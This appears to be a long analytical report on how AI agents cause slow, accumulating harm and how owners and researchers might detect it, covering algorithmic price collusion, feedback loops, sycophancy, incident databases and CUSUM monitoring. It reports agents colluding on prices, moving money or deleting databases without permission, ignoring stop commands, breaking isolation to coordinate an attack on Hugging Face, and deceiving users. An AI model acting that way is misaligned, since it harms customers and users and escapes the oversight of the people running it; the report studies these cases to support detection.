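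The most relevant finding for delayed harm is that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the programs. Assad and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign of learning, because margins should have jumped at once if the programs had simply been bad at competing. An authority that checked margins six months after adoption would have found no rise. The evidence for the delay is weaker than the evidence for the rise, because it comes from the working paper and depends on adoption dates that the economists had to infer.

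Other field studies have similar findings. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites research in which uneven adoption of faster pricing technology raised prices for all sellers. It also cites a study of Amazon that found price changes consistent with sellers avoiding competition without an agreement. Most research on learning programs covers only two sellers.

### Language models as sellers

The best reason to doubt that Q-learning programs would do much harm outside a laboratory was that they learn slowly. Language models don't have this limitation because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents into a market much like the one Calvano and colleagues had used, for 300 periods per run. For a shop that changes its prices once a day, 300 periods take ten months, while 850,000 take more than 2,000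 years.

Each agent received the prices of the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The instruction was to maximize profit in the long run, with no mention of cooperation, retaliation or the fact that the competitor was also a machine. Over the last 50 periods of the runs, prices were well above the competitive level.

Small differences in the wording of the instruction had large effects. One version repeated the importance of profit, and another pointed out that lowering the price usually increases sales. Both led to high prices, but the first led to higher ones, with total profits close to those of a monopolist.

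To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an early period and replaced an agent's saved plans with a single sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices than it had without the change, so the notes an agent carries from one period to the next were part of the loop. In the latest version of the paper, from August 2026, they also report that the main result holds with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

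Whether language models keep prices high depends heavily on how a firm uses them. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested a harsher market, in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that set one price per period and saw the full history of the rival's prices still kept prices high. Other agents saw only a summary of past results and, every 25 periods, set a new probability for each possible price. When two of these competed, prices moved toward cost.

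Prices were less stable in mixed markets. One agent set a high price as an anchor, and the other learned to stay just below it and take the customers. The first occasionally cut its price briefly to win sales back. Prices never settled, but both sellers could keep them above cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who examines only the model and its instructions will miss much of what determines the price.

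All these experiments simplify real markets. A gasket shop's customers, for example, care about delivery and advice as well as price. But the experiments do show that two agents can raise prices with harmless instructions and no contact with each other. The sellers also have little reason to notice. If the espresso-parts firm and a competitor both let agents set their prices, the owner will see higher profits while customers pay more. Asking the model doesn't help either, since GPT-4 answered that it would not lead a seller to collude when Fish and colleagues asked.

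The law may not cover such cases. Clark and Ershov note that competition authorities have focused on explicit communication between companies, so a company that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no rule in most jurisdictions. Fish and colleagues report that in May 2026 a US Department of Justice official said a company has no serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works.

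### Did rent-setting software raise rents?

The best-known dispute about automated pricing concerns RealPage, whose software suggests rents for apartment buildings in the United States. Plaintiffs filed more than 20 lawsuits against the company in 2022 and 2023, claiming that the software allowed landlords to coordinate on higher rents.

The alleged loop differs from the one between petrol stations because it runs through a shared program. Many landlords send their data to the program and receive suggested rents. If they follow the suggestions, the new rents enter the data and support the next suggestions. Clark and Ershov compare this to a "hub-and-spoke" cartel, in which companies coordinate through a third party without having to speak to one another.

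The innocent explanation is that the software predicts demand better. A landlord who used to underestimate what tenants would pay will raise the rent after adopting it, even if no other landlord uses it. Higher rents in buildings with the software therefore fit both explanations, and housing shortages and higher incomes also raise rents.

*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, 2024) found some evidence that pricing software improves prediction and some that its users coordinate. Rents rose more in good times and fell more in bad times in buildings with the software than in other buildings in the same market, as better prediction would imply. But the paper's statistical model also fitted the data better when it assumed that users of the software coordinated. The second finding depends on how the model represents tenants and landlords, so it is weaker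 evidence than a direct comparison of rents.

The software plausibly raised some rents by weakening competition, but this is less certain than the claim about petrol. The petrol study could compare stations that had competitors with stations that had none, and markets where every station adopted pricing software with markets where only some did. The same comparisons would help for apartments, but the first would be hard to make because almost every landlord in a city has competitors.

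### When an agent's output becomes its next input

A feedback loop can also form around a single company's model. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) studied language models whose outputs change what they observe next. In one simulation, a model wrote posts for a social network, was shown which had attracted more attention, and used those to write the next ones. Over successive rounds, the posts became more engaging but also more toxic, although nobody had asked for toxic posts.

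In another kind of loop, the agent changes its approach after an error. For example, an agent trying to pay an invoice learns that the account holds too little money and moves money from another account without permission. The error message triggers the harmful step, so a test in which every payment succeeds would not reveal it. Pan and colleagues therefore concluded that tests with fixed inputs are insufficient.

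These results are out of date as measurements because the models belonged to the GPT-4 generation. The pricing experiment with GPT-5.2 is a newer test of a similar structure, since each price changes the market history that the agent reads next. The effect persisted in that experiment, but it tested only pricing, not toxic posts or unauthorized payments.

The espresso-parts firm could create the same loop with its newsletter. If the agent writes each issue in the style of the one that sold the most, by June it may be writing "only a few left in stock" about parts the firm has hundreds of.

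### Agreement, memory and reliance

An agent and its user can also amplify each other. Suppose the owner of a firm asks in April whether the quick refunds are working. The agent says yes, quotes three grateful customers, and saves a note that the owner likes reading about happy customers. The next weekly report opens with more quotes like these. Encouraged, the owner asks less about costs, so the agent learns less about what else the owner might want to know. The owner's picture of the firm becomes steadily rosier, even though every report can be accurate.

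In this loop, the agent agrees with the user, memory carries the agreement into later sessions, and the user comes to rely on the agent. Researchers have measured some of these steps separately. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models endorsed questionable views of a situation far more often than people did. In other research, users readily took personal advice from assistants, but their well-being did not improve. Models that agreed too easily also made users more dependent and less inclined to act for the benefit of others.

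These studies support the links between agreement and reliance, but they don't follow the whole loop over months. Anderson and colleagues also describe press reports of users who lost touch with reality during days or weeks of intense conversation with an assistant that kept affirming them. Such cases show how a severe loop might look, but not how often it occurs or how many of the users would have become ill anyway.

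The argument that memory strengthens the feedback loop between a person and an assistant rests largely on a comparison with social media. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a process common to both, in which a service observes a person, infers something, adapts what it presents and observes the response. A social media feed mostly selects from existing posts, while an assistant can write a new answer to fit the person's latest objection. It can also understand what the person says outright about fears or relationships, and remember it in the next session.

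Researchers have measured feedback effects on social media. In one study, people who received approval for posts expressing moral outrage later posted more outrage. The researchers measured what people wrote, not how angry they felt. In another study, social media use was associated with higher momentary well-being for some adolescents, lower well-being for others and almost no difference for the rest. An average over all users could therefore hide both harm and benefit.

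Li, Jiang and Liu call the tighter loop a hypothesis, which seems right. Adapting to a person can help as well as harm, and they mention studies in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness over a week. A direct test would give similar people the same assistant, with or without memory, for several months, then compare how well each group judged its own situation. For business owners, it could compare their profit estimates with their accounts.

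Some systems may also make people easier to predict by influencing them. Chan and colleagues cite work showing that a program trained to predict what users want can shift users' interests instead of improving its predictions. An ordering agent could do something similar by recommending parts it already has in stock. Its sales forecasts would then look increasingly accurate because its recommendations helped make them come true.

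### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

Most of the loops so far take months or years, but in July 2026 a loop among OpenAI's agents did damage within days. During an evaluation of their hacking abilities, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

METR's investigation of the incident, published in August, describes how the behaviour spread. About 1,200 agents were each supposed to work in isolation, but they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that nobody had authorized. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation was scored, more than stealing the answers.

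Isolation is meant to keep *g* in the formula at zero between agents, so that one agent's bad idea stays with that agent. The board raised *g* by letting agents read what others had found, add something and leave the result for the next reader. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. If it began with one agent and grew over the full three days, the number of participants must have doubled about every eight hours on average.

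The volume of messages makes some mutual influence very likely, but the counts alone do not prove that agents recruited one another. Agents with the same model, task and scoring may hit on the same idea independently, and 700 separate decisions would produce the same total. To measure the influence, an investigator would have to check whether agents that had read the board joined more often or sooner than similar agents that had not.

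Although the attack moved quickly, OpenAI did not find that its own agents had probably carried it out until 20 July, nine days after it began. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI could in principle have noticed a problem earlier, because even one message between agents that should have had no contact meant that their isolation had failed.

The case also suggests that crossing organisational boundaries is not always the main reason loops escape control. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, and can therefore act on all of them, from shared platforms and from the open internet, where nobody governs all of them. OpenAI ran all 1,200 agents, so it could have cut the connection between them, but only once it knew the connection existed. Hugging Face had no such power.

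### When feedback dampens harm

Feedback can also shrink an effect, when *g* is negative. Suppose the firm's accountant checks the stock every week and takes half of the last excess off the next order. With *g* = −0.5 and a push of one box, the excess settles at 1/1.5, or about 0.67 boxes, compared with one box without feedback.

A correction can be too strong. At *g* = −1.2, a surplus leads to a cut that causes a shortage, the shortage leads to a larger order, and the swings grow. This can easily happen when information arrives late. If an owner learns of the surplus in June and stops all orders, the gaskets may run out in July, and the complaints then push the agent to order more than before.

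Competition is the main force holding prices down. Bichler and colleagues ran 21 pairings of conventional learning programs, leaving out one method known to tend toward high prices. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings ended near the competitive price. Calvano and colleagues did find high prices using a different learning method, but later studies found that this result depends on settings such as how much the programs experiment.

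Even in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, competition weakened the loop. The profit gain fell from 85% with two sellers to 56% with four, and it dropped below 60% when a seller entered and left the market at random. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) adds that high prices are harder to sustain when agents differ. For example, if one seller puts less weight on future profit than the other, it has more to gain from cutting its price today. Real markets contain many such differences, which is a good reason to expect smaller effects there than in experiments with two identical agents.

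Complaints reduce harm only if the people affected can tell that something is wrong and have someone to tell. A customer whose gasket is missing will write to the firm, but a driver who pays a few cents more per litre can't see the station's margin and has nothing definite to complain about. Complaints can also feed the loop, as those about missing parts do at the espresso-parts firm.

Other people can interrupt a loop between an agent and its user. If the owner's colleague asks in May how much the refunds cost, the answer does not depend on the tone of the weekly reports. This works best when the colleague has a separate source of information. If she reads only the agent's summary, she will probably share the owner's impression, and her agreement will add no protection.

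Quick reactions between competitors can spread a price cut in the short term but discourage cuts over time. Clark and Ershov report that after adopting pricing software, petrol stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. On the day of a cut, drivers pay less at both stations. But a station that expects an immediate match will win few customers by cutting its price, so it has little reason to cut first.

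## How often has slow harm from agents been recorded?

Public records of AI failures are biased toward sudden, visible damage. A driver who pays a few cents more per litre because two pricing programs have stopped competing will not report an AI incident, but a company that loses its database to an agent may well report it, and if it doesn't, a journalist might. The study of 695 incidents by Wang and colleagues is still the best place to start, because it includes a category for failures that develop over time.

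### How the 695 incidents were chosen

Wang and colleagues searched two public repositories of reported AI incidents. On 17 June 2026, the AIAAIC repository held 2,249 records and the AI Incident Database held 1,505. They looked for the names of 98 agent products, the label "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot", and found 950 candidates. They checked each against its news reports and removed 255 in which the system was not an agent, nothing had failed, or the failure had not arisen between the agent and people.

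The search missed some incidents. The researchers checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records left out of the search results and found that 23 belonged in the study. If the rest are similar, about 230 incidents are missing, and the 695 incidents in the study are roughly three-quarters of the relevant ones.

Two researchers then described what had gone wrong in 200 of the incidents and grouped the descriptions. After more than sixteen rounds of revision, they had 12 failure modes in three stages. They also coded each incident for the system's autonomy, which was low if a person took part in each of the system's contributions and high if the agent led while people only delegated, approved or watched. The low-autonomy incidents include chatbots and voice assistants, so the study covers much more than long-running agents.

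| Stage | Failure mode | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the work | Unclear role of the agent | 88 | 63 | 25 |
| | Unclear source of information | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| | Insufficient control | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| | Boundary violation | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| After an error | Undetected failure | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| | No time to intervene | 60 | 6 | 54 |
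| | Failed intervention or handover | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| | No effective repair | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| | Overextended authority | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| | Dependency | 54 | 49 | 5 |
| | All incidents | 695 | 453 | 242 |

An incident can have several modes, so adding the rows counts some incidents more than once. Between 56 and 154 incidents, or 8% to 22% of the total, have at least one of the three modes that arise over time. At high autonomy, the range is 28 to 46 incidents, or 12% to 19%. By comparison, 38% of all incidents involve boundary violations, where an agent does more than the user thought they had delegated. In one such incident, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

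### What "over time" includes

Overextended authority is the only one of the three modes with more cases at high autonomy than at low. It covers permissions that last longer or extend further than their purpose requires, as in the Kiro outage. In a low-autonomy case, Microsoft Copilot kept returning content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them.

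Most dependency cases involve emotional attachment to a chatbot, but one of the five at high autonomy much more closely resembles weakening supervision. A Tesla driver had used the car's Autopilot regularly for months before a fatal crash. On his last trip, Autopilot was engaged for 37 minutes. He had his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds during that time, despite 13 warnings.

However, the category does not measure how long harm took to develop. Microsoft's chatbot Tay counts as drift, although it changed within sixteen hours. The flawed applications built with Lovable count as undetected failures, although such flaws can last for months. The study also excludes failures that happen entirely among agents, unless they affect people. The three counts could therefore be higher or lower than the true number of slow cases in the repositories.

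Drift was also the hardest mode to identify consistently. The two researchers independently coded 139 incidents and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.74 for drift, the lowest of the 12 modes, and 0.91 for having no time to intervene. Both values show good agreement, but coders can more easily agree that nobody could have stopped a deletion than that an agent's behaviour gradually changed.

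### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its data on 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing. It used an access token for Railway, the company's cloud provider, to delete the live database and its backups with a single command. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Afterwards the agent said, "I violated every principle I was given".

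In many recorded cases, an agent did its damage within a single task. Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's live database although he had told it to change nothing. Google's Antigravity agent erased a drive partition while clearing one project's cache. An OpenClaw agent deleted more than 200 emails while their owner, an alignment director at Meta, sent it commands to stop. Of the high-autonomy incidents in the table, 54 left people no time to intervene, almost twice as many as involved overextended authority.

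The repositories can also record slow harm when it ends in a visible event. They include a boy's ten-month attachment to a chatbot, which ended in his suicide, and the Tesla driver's months of growing reliance. If autonomous agents often caused slow harm, some of it should have appeared by now in lawsuits, bankruptcies or audits. Sudden damage also has familiar remedies, such as access tokens with narrow permissions and separate backups. A small firm with only an afternoon for safety work should start with these remedies, whether or not the sceptic is right about slow harm.

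### What the records leave out

One reply is that the repositories mostly collect events with a date and a victim. For example, an entry in the AI Incident Database describes how Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. The entry covers four runs but has one date, 30 July 2026. The espresso-parts firm's surplus of gaskets has no obvious date, and the only victim is the firm, which has little reason to publicise it.

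According to Wang and colleagues, neither repository records how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether it had to pass a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the result, or who was harmed. A record would also need the date of the first contributing step to show that the harm built up over time.

The PocketOS case shows why that date matters. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the founder, Jer Crane, blamed "systemic failures" rather than a single mistaken command. Crane had an obvious interest in spreading the blame, but the token could already delete live data before the agent began its task, which supports his view. If someone had issued the token a year earlier, the danger would have existed for a year, even though the deletion took only nine seconds.

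People who notice harm may still not be able to trace it. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, note that the victim sees what an agent does, while the company hosting the model has the logs that identify the account behind it. They propose placing a distinctive phrase, such as an invented reference code, where the agent will read it. The hosting company then searches its logs for that phrase within a short period. This can identify an agent that is still active, but it is less useful for harm that began months earlier, because the method assumes companies keep logs only for a limited time.

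Slow harm may also not have had enough time to appear. The incidents go back to 2016, but most of those involving highly autonomous agents are recent, and agents that keep running between tasks reached the mass market only in 2026. Damage that takes a year to develop would mostly be missing from a collection that ends in June.

Because of these gaps, slow harm could be common without appearing in the records. The same gaps would exist if slow harm were rare, so they are not evidence that it is common.

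### METR's list of 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is stricter and includes only incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention. This rule excludes most slow harm that comes from harmless-looking steps. The owner of the espresso-parts firm wanted the agent to order gaskets, so no single order would qualify. The list therefore can't be used to estimate how often such cases occur.

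The list can't show how common deliberate overstepping is either. Eighteen incidents come from METR's own tests, where it selected the most interesting of over 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its new models, and only three come from OpenAI. This difference may reflect how much each company publishes. Companies shared the remaining two incidents anonymously.

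METR scores each incident for overreach, meaning how far an agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. Neither score measures how long the harm took to build up. Twenty-five of the 44 incidents involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. But no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents.

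That should make slow harm easier to reconstruct afterwards, because the logs should still contain the steps. It helps less with catching such harm early, because a monitor that looks for disobedience would find none in three months of reasonable gasket orders. METR also says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to notice or report.

### The trajectory neglect argument

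Li and colleagues, who compared AI assistants with social media, argue that safety work in general, like the repositories, underestimates harms that depend on a history of use. They call this trajectory neglect and attribute it to a focus on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents.

They give three reasons why slow harm gets less attention. It has no striking moment that people can picture. Its cause is hard to establish, since someone who grows lonely while using an assistant may be using it because of the loneliness. Researchers also have to choose an outcome, a starting point and a period before they can measure slow harm, whereas they can score a single answer immediately.

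Li and colleagues warn especially against concluding that a system is safe for long use because a sample of its answers contained nothing unacceptable. They are right, just as a firm can place forty orders that are each within its spending limit and still be unable to afford all forty. But the claim that people underestimate slow harm is harder to support, because it requires knowing how large the harm is. Harm that is hard to see may be serious or small, and the paper doesn't measure its size.

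The cited evidence comes mostly from studies of chatbots and is mixed. In one study, using an overly agreeable assistant for three weeks affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social contact. A four-week randomized trial of chatbot use found no significant effects from the assigned conditions. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this doesn't show that the extra use caused them.

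Li and colleagues also consider the objection that long studies are expensive and could delay useful products. They answer that a tool for one isolated task needs less evidence than a persistent personal adviser, and that developers can try reversible safeguards while research continues. Their answer is sensible but hard to apply to an agent whose job keeps growing after release. Looking for slow patterns can also require storing sensitive histories, which they acknowledge could create a new privacy risk.

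### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) makes a similar argument about entire societies. An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or permanently reduce what humanity can achieve. On the decisive view, the danger is an abrupt event, typically caused by an AI system far more intelligent than people. On the accumulative view, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

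Kasirzadeh describes how a small disturbance might spread through connected systems while feedback amplifies it. Past some threshold, another small disturbance can abruptly change the whole system. She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, in which manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, mass unemployment and the loss of rights make one another worse.

Kasirzadeh objects that the decisive view treats such everyday harms as a separate subject and so leaves out how they could combine. A defender of the decisive view could reply that slow damage gives people time to notice and repair it. Kasirzadeh's diagram includes temporary recoveries, but she assumes that society still becomes more fragile overall.

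The accumulative view has other weaknesses. Kasirzadeh leaves the thresholds for later work, so nobody can use her account to say how close a society is to collapse. The thought experiment shows that the story is coherent but doesn't show that it is likely. The collapse still needs a trigger, and people could disagree about whether the trigger or the earlier damage mattered more.

The last point applies to small cases too. Suppose the espresso-parts firm has put its spare cash into gaskets, and one large customer then pays two weeks late. The firm can't pay wages on time, though its usual reserve would have covered them. An incident report might mention only the late payment.

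### Evidence that would decide

Researchers could follow many agents from their first day and count failures per 10,000 steps. For agents whose work stays the same, the failure rate should rise with age if accumulation matters, and stay roughly constant if sudden mistakes are the main problem.

But older agents may get harder work, and owners may shut down troublesome ones early. To deal with both problems, the researchers could randomly choose half the agents and regularly clear their extra permissions, old notes and scheduled jobs. If those agents failed as often as the others, the sceptic's case would be much stronger.

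Researchers could also take a random sample of sudden incidents and work out when the conditions that made each one possible arose. They would have to decide beforehand which conditions count, because almost every accident has some old cause. The PocketOS incident would count as a case of excess access, but not of an agent accumulating that access itself, because a person issued the token.

Neither method would find harm that never leads to a noticeable failure. To find it, auditors would have to randomly choose firms that use agents and compare their stock, refunds and prices with those of similar firms that don't. The study of German petrol stations did something close to this, because its data covered every station, whether or not a driver had complained.

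## How long does each route take to show, and what reveals it sooner?

The detection horizon is the time before a given measurement could show that harm is building, and it can range from minutes to more than a year. A list of an agent's logins can reveal one that is no longer needed as soon as the task that required it ends. In German markets where every petrol station had adopted pricing software, margins didn't begin to rise for about a year.

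The studies of the five routes used different methods, and none compared all five. The table below combines their results and is not itself a published finding.

| Route | What accumulates | What sets the pace | Earliest signal | Interval seen in the evidence | Cheapest early check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing permissions and resources | Access that still works | Number of tasks and new connections | A login that no current task needs | Overstepping within a single session; no measurements over months | Compare the list of access with current tasks |
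| Weakening supervision and skill | Unread approvals and missed practice | Requests for attention, calendar time for skill | A dangerous test request that the reviewer approves | About 50 requests for attention; three months for skill | Plant a test request; do the job by hand for a day |
| Movement away from the original goal | Lost rules and copied habits | Length of the context and number of summaries | A rule missing from a summary | The first summary | Give the same case to a fresh copy of the agent |
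| Hidden defects | Faults that nothing has triggered yet | Number of changes, then trigger events | A failed test with a rare input | Over two months after the first report, in the Lovable case | Try rare inputs on a copy of the system |
| Feedback with other actors | An effect that returns in each round | Rounds of interaction | Higher margins only where several agents compete | Three days at Hugging Face; about a year at petrol stations | Compare many agents or firms |

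The intervals are only a rough guide. Some describe how long an effect took to appear, while others describe how long a known problem lasted, and several come from a single case.

The last column lists three kinds of check. An owner can read permissions off a list at any time. Somebody has to run a test to learn about skill, goal adherence or hidden defects. Feedback between competing agents usually shows up only in data from many agents or firms.

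### Reading permissions off a list

Anyone with the right account can look up an agent's access on any day, so how long an unnecessary permission goes unnoticed depends on the time between audits. Suppose the espresso-parts firm's agent gains one unnecessary permission each week. If the owner audits every four weeks, each one exists for an average of two weeks before an audit can find it, and about two are open at any time. If the owner audits every 13 weeks, both averages rise to six or seven.

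A reminder when the firm marks the urgent order as complete would be more useful than an alert for every new permission. Most permissions are necessary on the day somebody grants them, and the supplier login became unnecessary only when the order arrived.

Even a short delay before a problem shows may be too long to prevent damage. In the authorization benchmark, agents overstepped within a single task, so a monthly audit would have come too late. An audit limits how much unnecessary access agents have, but it doesn't control what they do with that access between audits.

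Parts of the other routes can also be inspected directly. A program can check in seconds whether the owner's rules still appear in the agent's latest summary, and the settings show whether a user has switched off permission requests. These checks reveal a missing rule or a missing reviewer, but not whether the agent follows its remaining rules or whether the reviewer pays attention.

### Testing people

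Nobody records how well a person can spot a bad order. The firm could wait and count the bad orders that get through, but that can take a very long time.

The Polish colonoscopy study found a fall of six percentage points in the detection rate only by combining the work of 19 doctors. A study needs about 820 examinations before the change and 820 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size at the usual level of statistical significance. The doctors averaged about 42 examinations each in the three months before AI arrived, so at that rate a single doctor would need almost five years to complete the 820 examinations after the change.

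A designed test is much faster because it contains many difficult cases at once. Suppose the firm mixes 20 harmful orders into a pile of harmless ones and asks the colleague who used to do the purchasing to find them, which takes an afternoon. If she recognises 90% of harmful orders, she will find 18 on average. If she is rusty and recognises only 60%, she will find 12. If the firm treats a score of 15 or lower as a warning, the test will flag a rusty colleague about 95% of the time and a competent one about 4% of the time.

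This only measures what she can do when she is concentrating. To find out whether she concentrates on an ordinary day, the firm needs unannounced test requests mixed in with the real ones, like the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed its testers. The owner can't learn much from one test, because even a careful reviewer sometimes misses one. There is more reason to worry if she misses at least two out of five. A reviewer who catches 50% of test requests would do that about 81% of the time, but one who catches 90% would do it only 8% of the time. At one test request a week, this takes five weeks.

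### Testing the agent and its work

The owner can check for goal drift by giving ten recent complaints to the current agent and to a fresh copy without its history, with neither able to send real refunds. A person still has to judge any differences in their responses, because the history may contain a good reason for treating a customer differently.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, made a similar comparison with 48 maths problems, each revealed over several user messages. GPT-4o-mini solved 43 problems when it saw only the user's messages, but 33 when it also saw its own earlier replies. Mistral-7B's score fell from 17 to 3, often because it was still asking for more information after the last message. These are older models, and the failures look more like lost capability than a changed goal. But the comparison shows that an agent's own history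 can damage its work even when the user provides the same information.

Hidden defects can show sooner under fault injection, which means deliberately creating a fault or an unusual condition to see what happens. The firm could place an order in Swiss francs on a copy of its web shop, set the clock to 29 February, or remove a file that the nightly job needs. A defect whose trigger normally arrives once in 500 days on average can then show within a few minutes.

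This method works only if somebody thinks of the trigger. An agent can suggest a long list of unusual inputs, but the agent that assumed all prices were in euros may not suggest francs.

The owner can also plant defects to help estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose the owner adds ten known defects to a copy of the shop's code, and a reviewer finds six of them along with 12 real defects. If the real defects are as easy to find as the planted ones, the reviewer has found about 60% of them, so the code had about 12/0.6 = 20 real defects and about eight remain. The estimate will be too low if the real defects are harder to find, which is likely when the owner plants obvious ones.

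### Comparing many firms

Testing is less useful for detecting feedback between competitors because each firm sees only its own part of the loop. If the espresso-parts firm's margins rise by 3%, the cause may be a pricing program, a cheaper supplier or a good month.

Comparing firms can separate these causes. Suppose prices for the same part vary between firms for ordinary reasons, with a standard deviation of about 10%. If 10 firms use pricing agents and 10 do not, the difference between the two groups' average prices has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, which is too large to detect a real effect of 3%. With 100 firms in each group, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points, and the effect becomes detectable. The two groups must be similar in other ways, and showing this took considerable effort in the petrol study.

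A competition authority, a large marketplace or the company that provides the agents might have such data, but a firm of eight people doesn't.

The firm could still estimate by itself how strong its loop with the supplier is. It could order ten extra boxes in randomly chosen weeks and see how the supplier's price responds.

### One bad day or many slightly bad ones

Many warning signs arrive as daily numbers, such as refunds, orders or rejected requests. Suppose the espresso-parts firm normally gives 10 refunds a day with a standard deviation of 4. A simple alarm goes off when a day is more than three standard deviations above the average, which here means more than 22 refunds. On normal days this happens about once in 740 days. (An alarm that also reacts to unusually low numbers would go off twice as often, about once in 370 readings, the figure in SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*.)

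Now suppose that on 1 April the average rises to 12 refunds a day, half a standard deviation more than before. A day with 12 refunds is ordinary, and the chance of exceeding 22 on a given day is still only 0.6%. The alarm takes 161 days on average to go off, which is until 9 September, and by then the firm has given about 320 extra refunds.

The problem is that this alarm ignores everything that happened on earlier days. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which dates from 1954, adds the small differences together:

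*S*(today) = max(0, *S*(yesterday) + *x* − *k*)

Here *x* is how far today's number is above the normal average, measured in standard deviations. The allowance *k* lets *S* return to zero when nothing has changed, and the alarm goes off when *S* passes a threshold *h*. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, recommends setting *k* to half the shift you want to detect quickly, so *k* is 0.25 for a shift of half a standard deviation. A threshold of *h* = 8 gives about the same rate of false alarms as the simple rule.

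The owner could do this on paper. For refunds, *k* is 1 and *h* is 32, so each day the owner adds the number of refunds and subtracts 11, without ever going below zero. If the first four days have 14, 9, 13 and 12 refunds, the sum is 3, 1, 3 and then 4. The alarm goes off when the sum passes 32. After the rise on 1 April, this takes about 29 days on average, until 30 April. By then there have been about 58 extra refunds.

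| Rise in the daily average (standard deviations) | Average days until the single-day alarm | Average days until the CUSUM alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 740 | 740 |
| 0.25 | 336 | 84 |
| 0.5 | 161 | 29 |
| 1 | 44 | 11 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |

The CUSUM is much better at catching small changes and slightly worse at catching sudden, large ones. A firm can run both, but it will get more false alarms. Tracking more measures also adds false alarms. An owner who watches ten unrelated numbers with a CUSUM will get a false alarm from one of them about every 74 days. With a hundred numbers, that becomes about once a week, and the owner may start to dismiss the alarms as easily as they dismiss the agent's permission requests.

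### When daily numbers mislead

These figures assume that the daily readings are independent and normally distributed, and that the owner knows their usual average and spread. Real data from agents often violate all of these assumptions.

Daily readings are not independent if one day's events affect the next. A faulty batch of gaskets can cause refunds for a week, and the CUSUM will add them up as if they were separate warnings. If half of each day's deviation typically carries over to the next, the CUSUM will raise a false alarm about every two months instead of every two years, by a rough calculation.

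The estimate of the normal average can also be wrong. If the owner bases it on 16 days in March, the typical error is a quarter of a standard deviation, or one refund a day. If the estimate is one refund too low, false alarms come every 84 days instead of every 740. If it is one refund too high, the real rise to 12 refunds takes 84 days to detect instead of 29. The problem is more serious if the agent was already giving too many refunds in March, because the excess becomes part of the baseline.

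Refunds will also rise if the firm sells twice as many parts, even if the agent's behaviour doesn't change, so the owner should track refunds per hundred orders.

Text is harder still to monitor in this way. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) notes that classic methods often need to know how readings were distributed before the change, or assume they followed a simple pattern. This is impractical for the text that language models receive and produce. A common alternative is to have another model score the text and monitor the scores, but this works only as well as the scoring model.

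*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM to agents. Its method learns what technical measurements of an agent's activity look like in healthy runs, then adds up how surprising each new measurement is. The paper finds that the method must relearn the normal values for every deployment. For a long-running agent whose job keeps changing, this could mean recalibrating often, and each recalibration risks accepting some drift as normal.

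Şenol tested CUSUM and four other detectors on 100-turn conversations. In each conversation, a model had to track something that changed, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. Every turn had one correct answer, and the questions did not get harder. With the full conversation in context, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns. When a program supplied a correct summary of the current state instead, accuracy was 0.52 to 0.59 higher.

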